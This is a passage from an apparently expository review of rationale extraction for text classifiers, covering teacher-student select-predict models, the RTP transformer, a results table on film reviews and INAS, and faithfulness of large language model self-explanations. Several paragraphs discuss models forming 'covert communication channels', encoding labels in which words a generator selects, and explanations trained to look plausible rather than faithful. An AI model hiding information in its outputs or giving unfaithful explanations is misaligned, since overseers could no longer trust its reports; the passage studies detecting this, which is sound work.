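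The same doubt applies to the IMDB results. When trained with a teacher, both students classified reviews more accurately from a tenth of the text than networks of the same size did from the full text. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the full-text classifiers didn't learn. But the full-text classifiers had no teacher, and training them on a larger classifier's predictions might have helped them just as much. The student's generator also reads the whole review and has learned to copy a stronger model's choices, so the predictor may be able to infer the label from which words the generator selects.

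Dai and Goebel acknowledge that select-predict models can learn "covert communication channels". They answer that a student has little freedom to invent its own code because it has to match its teacher's selections. This is convincing only if someone has checked the teacher's selections for a code, because the student will learn to reproduce any code they contain. In these experiments, the evidence for the teacher's quality was its accuracy.

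Liu and colleagues offer a way to distinguish the hospital's name from a meaningless code without asking people what they would have marked. They say the 2016 model was meant to explain the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a particular model. The hospital's name meets this standard because it is correlated with cancer in the biased reports. A full stop that the generator includes in rationales for positive reviews and omits from those for negative ones does not, because the generator created the connection. An evaluator trained on random selections can detect the difference, as it did in the single-pixel test. Reporting the evaluator's accuracy next to the model's own would answer most of the objection without requiring annotation.

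### One transformer in every role

In August 2025, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* replaced the generator, the predictor and the complement predictor (a third player that tries to predict the label from the unselected words) with a single network. This network, the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), reads a text once and outputs both the class probabilities and a mask for every class.

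RTP learns to classify from complete texts, like any ordinary classifier. To train the mask m for the correct class, it blends each word's vector x with an uninformative padding vector b in two opposite ways:

rationale: m · x + (1 − m) · b

remainder: (1 − m) · x + m · b

A mask value of 0.8 keeps 80 percent of a word in the rationale and 20 percent in the remainder. The model takes both altered texts as input. One loss is low when the model predicts the correct class from the rationale, and another is low when it gives that class a small probability from the remainder. Further terms keep the mask short and smooth. Because the mask values are continuous, ordinary backpropagation can train them without sampling.

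These two losses change only how the model produces masks, not how it classifies the altered texts. The classifier therefore can't adapt to a poor selection, which removes the cause of interlocking. Using the mask as a code would also serve no purpose, because the mask doesn't influence the label.

The masks follow a design that Brinner and Zarrieß had introduced in 2023 for explaining existing classifiers. The model gives each word i a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the mask value for word j is

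mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ))

With a width of 3, a word with a weight of 4 adds 4 to its own sum, 2.87 to the sum of each immediate neighbour and 1.05 to the sum of each word two places away. A high-weight word therefore brings the words around it into the rationale, and the model doesn't need a separate penalty for every switch between selected and unselected words.

The 2023 method fits a new mask to every text, which takes hundreds of passes through the classifier. RTP learns to produce a mask in a single pass, but takes longer to train. Learning from many texts also seems to improve the masks, probably because the classifier's quirks on one text don't recur in others.

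### What the single model gives up

RTP predicts the label from the complete text, including the words it does not select, and uses masked versions of the text only to train the masks. It therefore cannot guarantee that unselected words had no effect on the prediction, which was the main promise of the 2016 design. The same network produces the mask and the label, but nothing in the architecture forces the label to depend on the selected words.

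The paper argues that its rationales are faithful because they explain the classification instead of dictating it. This claim needs measurement because it concerns how the classifier behaves. The table gives results for the ERASER film reviews and for INAS, a set of 954 scientific titles and abstracts about invasive species. The task in INAS is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. Rationale F1 is calculated for a selection as long as the human-marked text. Shapley value sampling measures each word's average effect when words are added in many random orders.

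| Data | Method | Label F1 | Rationale F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2016 model with BERT | 93.0 | 50.8 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Film reviews | Three players with BERT | 95.5 | 46.5 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| Film reviews | Mask fitted to each text | 96.5 | 42.3 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| Film reviews | Shapley value sampling | 96.5 | 42.6 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
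| Film reviews | RTP | 97.5 | 54.4 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| INAS | 2016 model with BERT | 75.3 | 27.0 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| INAS | Three players with BERT | 70.3 | 28.6 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| INAS | Mask fitted to each text | 77.6 | 35.1 | 0.040 | 0.459 |
| INAS | Shapley value sampling | 77.6 | 32.0 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| INAS | RTP | 77.7 | 41.6 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

Unlike most select-predict models, RTP keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, and its rationales agree best with the human marks. Its high comprehensiveness is less surprising, because one of its losses trains the masks to do almost exactly what this score measures. Its sufficiency on INAS is the worst of the five methods. Sufficiency favors a few strong words scattered through the text, and RTP's masks discourage that kind of selection.

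On both datasets, the researchers chose which version of a model to keep partly by how well its rationales matched human marks in the validation data, so the agreement with people didn't come from labels alone. RTP is probably the better choice for someone who wants accurate predictions with readable highlights, but it can't show that a particular passage played no part in the decision.

### Large language models

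The largest text model in these experiments is BERT Base, which is small by current standards. The 2025 survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* still describes rationale extraction as joint training of a generator and a classifier from labels. Its example is a system that selects text from a scan report to support a diagnosis of Crohn's disease. The survey concludes that simply asking a large language model to explain itself can't ensure a faithful explanation.

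Recent work on large models mostly tries to improve such self-explanations through training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the word that most influences a model's prediction and trains the model on example explanations built around it. The paper calls these examples "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful ones aren't available. After training, it checks the model's explanations against its behavior. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also tests explanations by probing the model's behavior. It argues against training methods in which a second model judges whether an explanation supports the correct answer, because this rewards plausibility.

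Some of this work has also changed the meaning of "rationale" from a selection of the input to newly written text. In *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025), two variants of a small language model write rationales and refine each other's. Each rationale is scored by how likely it makes the correct answer, and the variants are trained to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This resembles the feedback a predictor gives a generator and could have the same weakness, since a text that merely hints at the answer would also score well. Because these rationales are not selected from the input, they don't show which parts of it the model ignored.

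None of these three training methods makes a large language model answer from only a selected part of its input. *Breaking Free from MMI* comes closest to a practical connection, suggesting that rationale extraction could save memory by shortening the texts used to fine-tune large models for specialized fields. It also reports that its small select-predict model does about as well as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and sometimes better. In principle, the exclusion guarantee would extend to a large model if a separate generator cut the text first and the large model received only what was left, but how the generator chose what to cut would be as hidden as it was in 2016.
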